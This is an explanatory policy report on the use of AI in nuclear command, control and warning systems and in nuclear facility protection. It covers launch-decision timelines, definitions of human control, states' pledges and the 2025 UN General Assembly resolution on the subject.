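# Autonomy and accountability in AI systems used for nuclear security decisions

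## Nuclear decisions and where AI enters them

"Nuclear security" has two meanings. One is the command of nuclear weapons, which covers how a state detects incoming missiles, how its leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and how an order reaches the crews who would fire them. In the protective sense, it means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage or unauthorised access involving nuclear material or the facilities that hold it.

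Safeguards are separate from protection, though outsiders often group the two together. Guards protect nuclear material on a state's behalf. Safeguards are the inspections and analysis that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and polices the peaceful use of nuclear energy, uses to check that the state itself does not divert the material to weapons.

In all this work, people judge whether sensor readings and records point to a threat. Governments and companies now propose to give part of that judging to artificial intelligence (AI), which ranges from programs that sort radar tracks to the large language models behind chatbots. The time available varies enormously, and so do the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm at a fence sends a guard to check it unnecessarily, while one in missile warning could, at worst, start a nuclear war.

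### From the sensor to the launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The United States has published more about its system than most nuclear powers. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the number of components at over 250, including satellites, radars, airborne command posts and radio links. This figure is an estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The military services built the system piece by piece from the 1950s onwards, without an overall design. Computers were part of it from early on. The air-defence system SAGE used one of the first computer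 networks to connect warning to the centres that controlled interceptors. NC3 has to meet two competing demands, which the military calls "always/never": a president's order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on nuclear command, a briefing for members of Congress, puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russian territory at around 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that. To fire before an attack damages its weapons or command system, the United States would have to complete every step from detection to launch in that time. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten of those minutes, and the *Defense Primer* (2024) repeats that estimate.

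*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) breaks down the thirty minutes of a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer and a critic of the system. His timings are an informed reconstruction, not an official schedule.

An infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a missile's engine about one minute after launch and sends the data to several warning centres at once. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated, because they detect and track possible launches but leave human operators to interpret the result. AI could filter these signals. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software, which learns patterns from examples, to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi adds that software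 could compare a plume with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or identify odd readings from a failing sensor.

By the fourth minute, duty teams at two commands must assess the warning and report how confident they are that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. They can report no, medium or high confidence. The teams work at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces.

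Their main protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile warning with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a glitch that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of China's warning system, US forces must have this double confirmation before a retaliatory launch. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* explains that STRATCOM also uses it earlier, to set the threat level of an event that a satellite has detected. By Blair's timings, the ground radars detect the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, in mid-flight, when the president is already on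 the line, so the second sensor can still prevent a launch but not the call.

AI could also merge many data feeds into one picture at this step. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave companies until 24 September 2026 to offer such a tool. Its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), calls for software that combines video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports, attributes events to particular actors, and displays results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. The software should also provide a confidence score and a record of where the data came from. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the project in the context of missile defence in Ukraine and Iran, where overworked crews must ration expensive interceptors. The project covers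 space and missile threats in general, but it bears on nuclear command because the US early-warning network watches for both nuclear and conventional launches.

Estimating the intent behind a launch is harder than detecting it. A satellite can detect a launch, but telling a test from the start of a war requires political as well as physical information. Agahi doubts that AI systems understand the political and military context well enough to tell the difference.

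The conference with the leader takes up roughly minutes four to ten. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and to recommend an option. Blair writes that other participants only listen unless the president asks for their views. Software could assemble much of this briefing, including the state of the country's own forces and the likely targets of the incoming missiles. Computers already update the predicted impact areas as radar data come in.

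The president then has until about the seventeenth minute to choose. AI could draft the options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in a 2024 talk quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that if a president asked him for something, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He was talking about planning and said that AI must never make the decision. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, suggested in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview from March 2026, that software could also advise on targets, for instance by flagging one that an earlier strike had already destroyed. The president would still make the choice, but this kind of advice narrows it, because a president with seven minutes is unlikely to consider an option that isn't on the list.

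The order itself takes about three minutes. The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute, and officers there check the president's identity with the "Gold Codes" and transmit a message half the length of a tweet to submarines, missile crews and bombers. At a symposium covered by TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said AI could pick the fastest and most secure path for the message when an enemy may have compromised some of the channels. He thought this calculation was beyond a human operator.

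Execution begins when the crews authenticate the order with codes they hold. Land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the Russian warheads start to land. American submarines begin firing about ten minutes later. According to Vaddi, no US nuclear delivery system has autonomous capability today, though he could imagine weapons several decades from now that choose their own targets under a single presidential approval. People can make mistakes at this stage even without AI. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

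Blair's sequence would be too slow for a submarine attack, because it needs 22 minutes before the first American missile launches and a submarine's missile might arrive in 15. The United States would have to move much faster or absorb the attack and respond with the forces that survived. Waiting gives a president more time and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out, but any detonation on US territory would be catastrophic. AI could save time in reporting and briefing, but it could not bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner. It might therefore give the president only a few more minutes, mostly by cutting the time people now spend checking and explaining the warning.

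Many nuclear decisions would be made more slowly than a response to an attack warning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that in some crises leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. AI would then influence the decision mainly through the intelligence reports that accumulate beforehand, rather than through warning systems.

### Alarms at a guarded facility

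The protective chain is shorter. A sensor on a fence or a door raises an alarm. An operator in a central alarm station looks at the camera picture and judges whether an intruder, an animal or the wind set it off. If it is an intruder, the operator sends the guards, while walls, locks and vaults slow the intruder down. The protection fails if the guards take longer to arrive than the barriers hold after the first alarm.

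AI could sort nuisance alarms from real ones, recognise a person on a camera feed, or flag an employee who opens doors at unusual hours. The time pressure is similar to that in missile warning, but mistakes are easier to reverse because the operator can look again, send one guard to check, and stand the rest down.

In nuclear safeguards work, inspectors collect measurements, seals, camera images and a state's own accounts of its material, and analysts compare them over weeks or months. Software could search thousands of surveillance pictures for the few in which somebody moves a container. The IAEA raises an adverse finding with the state first and then with its governing board, and the state can dispute it at every stage. A wrong assessment may damage relations or leave a weapons programme undetected, but nobody has to act on it within ten minutes.

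### Control and answerability

The "loop" in the common phrases is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and the phrases describe where a person stands in it. A second group of terms concerns who must answer when something has gone wrong.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The system cannot act until a person has authorised the action | Software drafts a missile warning; an officer must press "send" |
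| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it | The warning goes out after ten seconds unless the officer cancels it |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts and no person can step in | The warning goes out at once; the officer reads it later |
| Decision-support system | Software that sorts, assesses or recommends, and leaves the choice to a person | A program ranks alarms by urgency; a guard chooses which to check |
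| Autonomy | The degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person's instruction | A patrol robot at a reactor site picks its own route |
| Meaningful human control | Control by a person who has the information, time and power to decide otherwise; states do not agree on a definition | An officer can see the radar data, has time to study them and may reject the software's warning |
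| Automation bias | Relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants | An operator reads "no intruder" and never looks at the camera |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's output that deserved acceptance | After a week of false alarms, an operator dismisses a real one |
| Responsibility | Having charge of a task, and fairly deserving praise or blame for how it goes | A technician skips a sensor test and so bears blame for the fault it would have revealed |
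| Accountability | The duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences | The technician must explain the skipped test to a board of inquiry |
| Liability | A legal duty to make good a harm, in some cases without any fault | A plant operator pays for damage although a supplier's software failed |
| Responsibility gap | A harm caused with the help of a machine for which no person can fairly be blamed | A warning program errs in a way that its makers, testers and users could not have foreseen |
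| Fail-safe review | A state's own examination of its nuclear systems for ways they could lead to mistaken or unauthorised use | A team checks whether a forged sensor reading could trigger an alert |

"Human in the loop" conveys little unless it is clear which action needs a person's approval. Two generals on the panel that TWZ covered used the phrase for different people. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant the president, who would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Neuman meant someone who makes sure that the data moving through the network are correct. The Defense Innovation Unit wants a single product whose alerts can serve an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow. A country could therefore require its president to approve any launch even though no person had reviewed the alert that prompted the decision.

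Following American doctrine, Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from NC3, the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises it. A promise that a human will make the decision concerns NC2 and, depending on its wording, may still allow a great deal of AI in NC3 equipment.

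### What is in use in 2026

Public evidence about AI in nuclear command is thin, and close observers describe it differently. In June, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Some nuclear work continued, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Three months later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise and that governments had only a limited understanding of the risks.

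Scharre and Depp disagree with Williams less than it seems, because they were ranking the Pentagon's priorities, while she was counting every application that could influence a nuclear decision, including intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations. By her count, tools that a military adopts for a conventional war may already be part of the nuclear problem.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, took a similar view in September 2025. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered indirect integration through neighbouring systems almost certain. The first claim is in tension with what serving officers had said earlier that year. Neuman told the symposium that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3,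 which ordinarily reads as a statement of intent. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who took part in the ChinaTalk interview, went further and called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because AI could greatly improve early warning. Shanahan's claim is easier to defend for formal decision procedures than for the NC3 systems that support them.

The AI wanted for the network is still some way off. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technology. Programmes often fail to mature, and agencies and commands keep intelligence data to themselves. This fits the back-seat judgement, and Correll has reason to want faster progress.

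*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article published in The New Republic in June 2026, gives the most alarming account. Drawing on contracts, government documents and commanders' public remarks, it describes a push to use AI "left of launch", meaning before an adversary's missile has left the ground. One of the firms it discusses, Rhombus Power, has a $200 million Air Force contract for a strategic decision-making platform and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate, but that rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. The contract is good evidence that the military buys forecasts of what adversaries will do, but it does not show whether those forecasts reach anyone who plans or advises on nuclear use.

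Most of what an outsider would need to know is secret. Vaddi called the integration of AI into each country's military "a well-kept secret". These public accounts do not establish which of the 250-odd American components run software that learned from data, how often that software errs, or what confidence score an alert needs before it reaches an officer. Northrop Grumman's track-sorting program was in development in 2024, and Agahi does not report whether it has since entered service. Even less is public about other countries. China is building a warning system that would let it fire back before an incoming strike lands, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Such a system brings the same false-alarm problem that the United States and the Soviet Union had in the Cold War. How much of the sorting China leaves to AI is unknown.

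Some uses of AI may be hidden even from decision-makers. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might inform an assessment that reaches a nuclear briefing with no mention of the model. Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option.

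## What states have promised about human control

Governments keep most details of the AI in their nuclear systems secret, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised or endorsed human control. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey last reviewed in July 2026 by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, quotes statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

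All seven texts call for people to stay in charge, but they differ in which steps they cover. Some cover both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the warning and advice that a leader receives beforehand. Others cover only the decision, and one American law covers only what happens after it.

### The wording, state by state

In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further in a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons. They undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends this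 commitment to steps that come before a leader's choice.

That October the Biden administration made nearly the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop", where the joint paper had said "control and involvement", and tied the promise to a president's decisions to begin and end nuclear use. The joint paper's wording reappeared in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The Arms Control Association records endorsements of the Blueprint by the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, but none by Russia, China or India.

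In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the administration may have intended no change. But the 2022 wording requires a human at every critical step, while a government could argue that it meets the "informing" part of the 2026 wording if one officer briefs the president.

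In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention the work that informs the decision. Biden's government had already promised more, so the wording reflects what Washington and Beijing could both accept rather than the limit of American policy.

In Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual defence law, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This principle protects the role of the people who transmit the order and fire the weapons after the president has decided. The Association's survey lists no later act of Congress on the subject, but it is a collection of policy statements rather than a legislative history, so Congress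 may have passed one that it omits.

In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, published two months before the joint paper, Britain promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". France has mostly relied on the joint paper, which it cited again in its report to the 2026 NPT conference.

Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. The quotation comes from an unofficial machine translation, so its exact wording may be unreliable. China's November 2025 arms control white paper calls it essential that humans take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

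India has worded its commitment in two ways within a year. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. In October the member of parliament Manish Tewari told the United Nations that India supported the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Misri's phrase could also cover an order to raise the alert level or move warheads, while Tewari's covers only use and has the weaker "should". The differences may only reflect loose drafting.

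Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It presented this as a principle that other states had already committed to, and the quoted passage does not describe Pakistan's own procedures.

### One warning under every text

Suppose that software merges satellite and radar data, puts the probability of a nuclear attack at 87 per cent and drafts three responses. No officer examines the underlying tracks. The president reads the result and picks the second option, and crews carry out the order by hand. The table applies each text to this case to show how they differ. It also includes General Assembly resolution 80/23, which the next part explains.

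| Text | What it covers | Must a human take part at the fusion stage? | Is the president's choice enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, if fusion counts as "critical" | No |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The same, for decisions by the US president | Yes, if fusion counts as "critical" | No |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | The same as the joint paper | Yes, if fusion counts as "critical" | No |
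| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the decision, "in all cases" | Unclear; a human briefer might be enough | No |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | No | Yes |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | No | No; people must also act to carry it out |
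| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A decisive human role in the nuclear field | Probably not | Probably |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Ultimate responsibility, and control of relevant weapons systems | Only if the software counts as part of a weapons system | Not quite; the weapons must stay under human control too |
| Indian statements, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons (February); the decision to use them (October) | No | Yes |
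| Pakistani statement | "Meaningful" control over decisions on use | Not expressly | Depends on "meaningful" |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Control and oversight, if the tool belongs to such a system | No |

The three texts with the widest wording depend on what "critical" means. It would be hard to argue that software for merging warning data is not critical when its output dominates a conference that lasts a few minutes. But a government could argue that merging the data is only preparation, and that the critical action is the duty team's report of its confidence in the warning, which an officer issues. The promise would then place a human after the data has been merged, when the officer may have nothing to judge by except the number the software produced.

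The phrase "in the loop" causes a separate difficulty in the American texts. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, covers weapons and requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them. It does not fit fusion software, which attacks nothing. For that software, the phrase has to mean, more loosely, that a person must approve the picture before the software can pass it on. None of the American texts specifies who that person is, what they must check or how long they must have, so an officer who approved the picture after two seconds would arguably satisfy them.

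China's wording has a different gap. Its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions, such as a launch that no leader ordered. In this case the leader did give the order, so if the warning was false, the launch would be authorised but based on a mistake, and human control of the weapons would not have prevented it.

Section 1638 would impede an electronic link running directly from the president's selection to the missile silos, a danger that does not arise in the case. The quoted principle would allow fully automated warning and advice, provided that people carried out the order.

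How much, if anything, Pakistan's word "meaningful" adds depends on whether it requires information as well as the freedom to refuse. A president who can refuse but cannot find out what the 87 per cent is based on has meaningful control if the freedom to refuse is enough, but may not if information is also required.

The narrower promises do not cover the uses that interest the largest nuclear powers. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Observer Research Foundation in India, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a think tank. She found that American sources stress warning and attack assessment, Chinese sources strategic early warning, and Russian sources swift threat detection and damage prediction. All three also discuss support for command decisions. The sources describe what AI might do and do not prove that anyone has deployed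 it. But if these states adopt such tools, they will probably do so first at the stages that the Biden-Xi sentence does not mention.

### What the General Assembly demanded

In 2025 Mexico tried to bring the whole system under a common formula with a draft resolution at the UN General Assembly. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta were the first co-sponsors, according to the Assembly's library record. The Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

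In the resolution, the Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until states have eliminated those weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this rule and put it into practice. The policies should state that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments should voluntarily tell relevant forums how they apply these policies, as far as national security allows. The Assembly also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session.

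The demand applies to systems, so it covers earlier steps than a promise about the final choice would. In the case above, a person would have to control and oversee the fusion software if it is part of a command, control and communications system. The Assembly did not specify whether sensors and warning software are. The word "initiate" is also ambiguous. A program that declares an attack probable does not order a launch, but it triggers the conference at which a president may order one. A strict reader could call that initiating a decision, though a nuclear-armed state would probably answer that the decision starts with the president.

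The Assembly explains in the preamble that it is concerned AI could distort the setting in which leaders decide, shorten the time they have, and produce "hallucinations" (confident but false output). It also takes note of earlier promises, including the Biden-Xi affirmation and the formula about "informing and executing" decisions. It attributes that formula to France and Britain alone, although the United States submitted the same wording with them in 2022.

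Supporters disagreed about how strong the text was. Zimbabwe (2025) read it as an unequivocal demand for total human control, and added that it did not authorise using or threatening to use the weapons. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition while seeking agreement, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the Assembly's disarmament committee. Switzerland also voted in favour, but its delegate complained that the text ignored what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons and was too vague about follow-up work.

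### Who voted against it, and why

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The First Committee had approved the draft a month earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025).

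France gave a joint explanation for itself, Britain and the United States on 31 October 2025, the day of the committee vote. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) opens with the three countries' shared goal of a world without nuclear weapons and calls the NPT the foundation for reaching it. According to Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, the three countries objected to the AI resolution because it ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. China abstained for similar reasons.

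The Assembly's resolution mentions opportunities for AI only in disarmament, for example in verifying that states have given up weapons. Two states without nuclear weapons also saw an imbalance. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland thought the resolution could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

But the lack of a paragraph about benefits is a better explanation for abstaining than for voting against. France, Britain and the United States had already promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision, which is close to what the Assembly demanded. The new burden was the request to publish how they keep that promise. Mennesson and Harjani infer that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against new expectations about their conduct, even from a resolution with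 no legal force. Analysts at the Observer Research Foundation similarly think the main nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. Neither account is based on a government's admission, but both fit the voting better than the stated reason does.

On the same day as the vote on the nuclear resolution, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 to 5. Neither France nor Britain voted against it or abstained. The United States opposed both resolutions. It warned that the broader one might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, and Klare considers its vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that outlook.

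Russia called the nuclear discussion premature because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet taken up the matter among themselves. This objection to the forum and timing would carry more weight if such talks were under way. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle, so the Assembly could have waited indefinitely for them to go first.

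According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the resolution did not cover risks from AI outside the command network, and that it did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and how much they disclose about them. The second objection matters for a smaller nuclear power, which may fear that publishing its procedures would help a stronger neighbour find weaknesses in them. The Assembly had tried to address that fear by making disclosure voluntary and subject to national security.

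India's abstention is harder to interpret. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that the resolution and India's February statement both rest on the conviction that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions. The Observer Research Foundation's analysts see little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. They also argue that a rigid doctrine would be too risky for India while its rivals adopt AI, which gives it a reason to affirm the principle but stay out of a process that might define it.

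Mexico had designed the draft to be easy to accept, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Mexico's delegate told the committee that the draft would create no new mechanism or process and would not affect the budget, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript.

### The meetings of 2026

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was the next chance to agree on a shared text. Its advantage over the General Assembly was that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, and this one ended in May without reaching it. The American, Russian and French assurances about human control therefore appear only in national reports, each in that state's own words.

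The broader resolution of 2025 set up three days of informal talks on military AI, held in Geneva in June. Governments and civil society groups took part, but the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional war, though many participants insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding. The participants largely agreed to keep talking but did not settle on a measure.

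Resolution 80/23 had placed AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in the autumn. In India's statement to the session on 19 October, Tewari acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". By 27 October the disarmament committee had approved Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The resolution refers to the failure of the NPT conference. China and Russia voted against it, while the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press (2026). It remains unclear whether the committee also voted on a successor to resolution 80/23. An agenda item guarantees debate but does not oblige any state to propose a new text.

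The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, has 75 parties, and its first review conference closed in New York on 4 December 2026. In their declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command, control, communication "and early warning systems" could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, and they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The warning explicitly covers early warning, whereas resolution 80/23 left doubt about sensors. All nine nuclear-armed states, which would have to act on the call for human control, boycotted the conference, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports.

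### What binds, and what the words mean

Of these texts, only section 1638 is law, and it is US domestic law. Congress worded it mildly, as a statement of policy that uses "should", and a later Congress can repeal it. The posture review was one administration's policy, which later administrations may rewrite. The Biden-Xi sentence is a political affirmation by two leaders, one of whom has left office.

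Resolution 80/23 does not legally bind states, although it uses the word "demands". The ban-treaty declaration places no duty on the nuclear-armed states, because none of them has joined the treaty. The NPT does bind its members, but the assurances that governments gave at its 2026 conference are statements of national policy that the members never adopted as a common rule.

A legal duty would need clearer wording, because none of the quoted texts defines "human control", "involvement", "oversight", "critical", "decisive" or "meaningful". The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, faced this problem when it compared China, India and the United States. Because official clarity was lacking, its researchers used technical, media and industry reports to examine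 where each state may be applying human control.

In its comment on an earlier General Assembly resolution about military AI, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker is responsible for a decision to use force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and technical qualities such as traceability and explainability into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define these terms.

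The objection has merit. If nobody has settled what "meaningful" requires, one government can accuse another of breaking the rule and neither can prove its case. A vague term may also let a state claim compliance without changing anything. In the fusion example, a government could truthfully report human involvement when an officer had only clicked a button.

The usual reply is that states define such terms by negotiating over them. The General Assembly called for common understandings in resolution 80/23, and Mennesson and Harjani see the resolution mainly as a forum for reaching them. They list the remaining questions: how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to ensure accountability when governments disclose so little. Switzerland took a similar position, voting for the resolution while criticising its lack of detail.

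Russia's own formula is no more exact, since it does not specify when human judgement plays "a decisive role". Russia objected to undefined terms in international agreements, and its formula appears in a national report, so this is not strictly a contradiction. But Russia also opposes binding measures on military AI, and it voted against the resolution that asked states to develop common understandings. Better definitions would address its objection to the wording, but not its other two positions.

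## Two views on AI that informs a human decision

Two views dominate the policy debate about AI that contributes to nuclear decisions. According to the first, AI may supply warnings, analysis and options as long as a person makes the decision. According to the second, having a person make the final decision is not enough, because whoever shapes the warnings and options also shapes the decision.

Neither side wants a machine to order a launch, and their dispute is about what happens before the president decides. In November 2024, General Cotton said that STRATCOM, his command, did not have and never would have a machine like the one in *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a computer controls American nuclear weapons (*STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, wrote in the Texas National Security Review that he had found no serious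 proposal to give a computer the launch decision (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin, 2025). That is slightly too strong, since a few American analysts have argued for automated retaliation, but neither view depends on them.

### The case for letting AI advise

In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) explained that his command, STRATCOM, had more data than its people could use. Its sources came in incompatible formats, new systems waited a long time for permission to run on military networks, and staff still typed in some data by hand. Senior leaders might therefore receive incomplete or conflicting reports. Cotton wanted AI to process this material and display it clearly, so that people could decide sooner and with better information.

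On this view, a president or duty officer would still not have read everything if AI were banned. Hurried staff would sort the data instead of software, and much of it would go unread.

Cotton also hoped to give leaders more time. In his *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee, he said that modernisation would "expand Presidential decision space", meaning the room a president has to weigh the options. TechSpot reports that he used the same phrase about AI. He told the senators that AI would speed up human decisions but remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. He also wanted it to help detect intruders in the command network, which would hardly affect the president's choice.

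Having more time to decide and deciding faster are different goals, though. If software cut sorting from four minutes to one, the president could have three more minutes to think, or the command could ask for an answer three minutes earlier. Cotton also spoke of "decision advantage", which means deciding faster and better than an adversary. His successor, Admiral Correll, has kept that aim, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. Commanders who think they are in a race have a reason to ask for the earlier answer.

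*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that AI could strengthen deterrence. Better early warning would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, and AI could help a country's forces survive a first strike and retaliate. A government that trusts its forces to survive also has less reason to fire before it is sure of the facts.

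Depp and Scharre expect these benefits only if designers divide the work sensibly between machines, which are often faster and more precise, and people, who often understand the context better. They reject the common arrangement in which a person watches the software for hours and is supposed to step in when it fails, because people cannot stay alert enough to do that. They want the Pentagon to decide how much of the underlying data a person must review and whether that person must take part in the analysis or only catch malfunctions. They argue that clear answers would also let the military adopt trustworthy AI sooner.

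One safeguard they raise is a "dual algorithm" rule, modelled on dual phenomenology, under which two AI systems trained on different data and built with different algorithms would have to agree. This would help against an attacker who had fooled only one of them. But the two systems are independent only if they fail in different circumstances, which is harder to establish for software than for a heat sensor and a radar.

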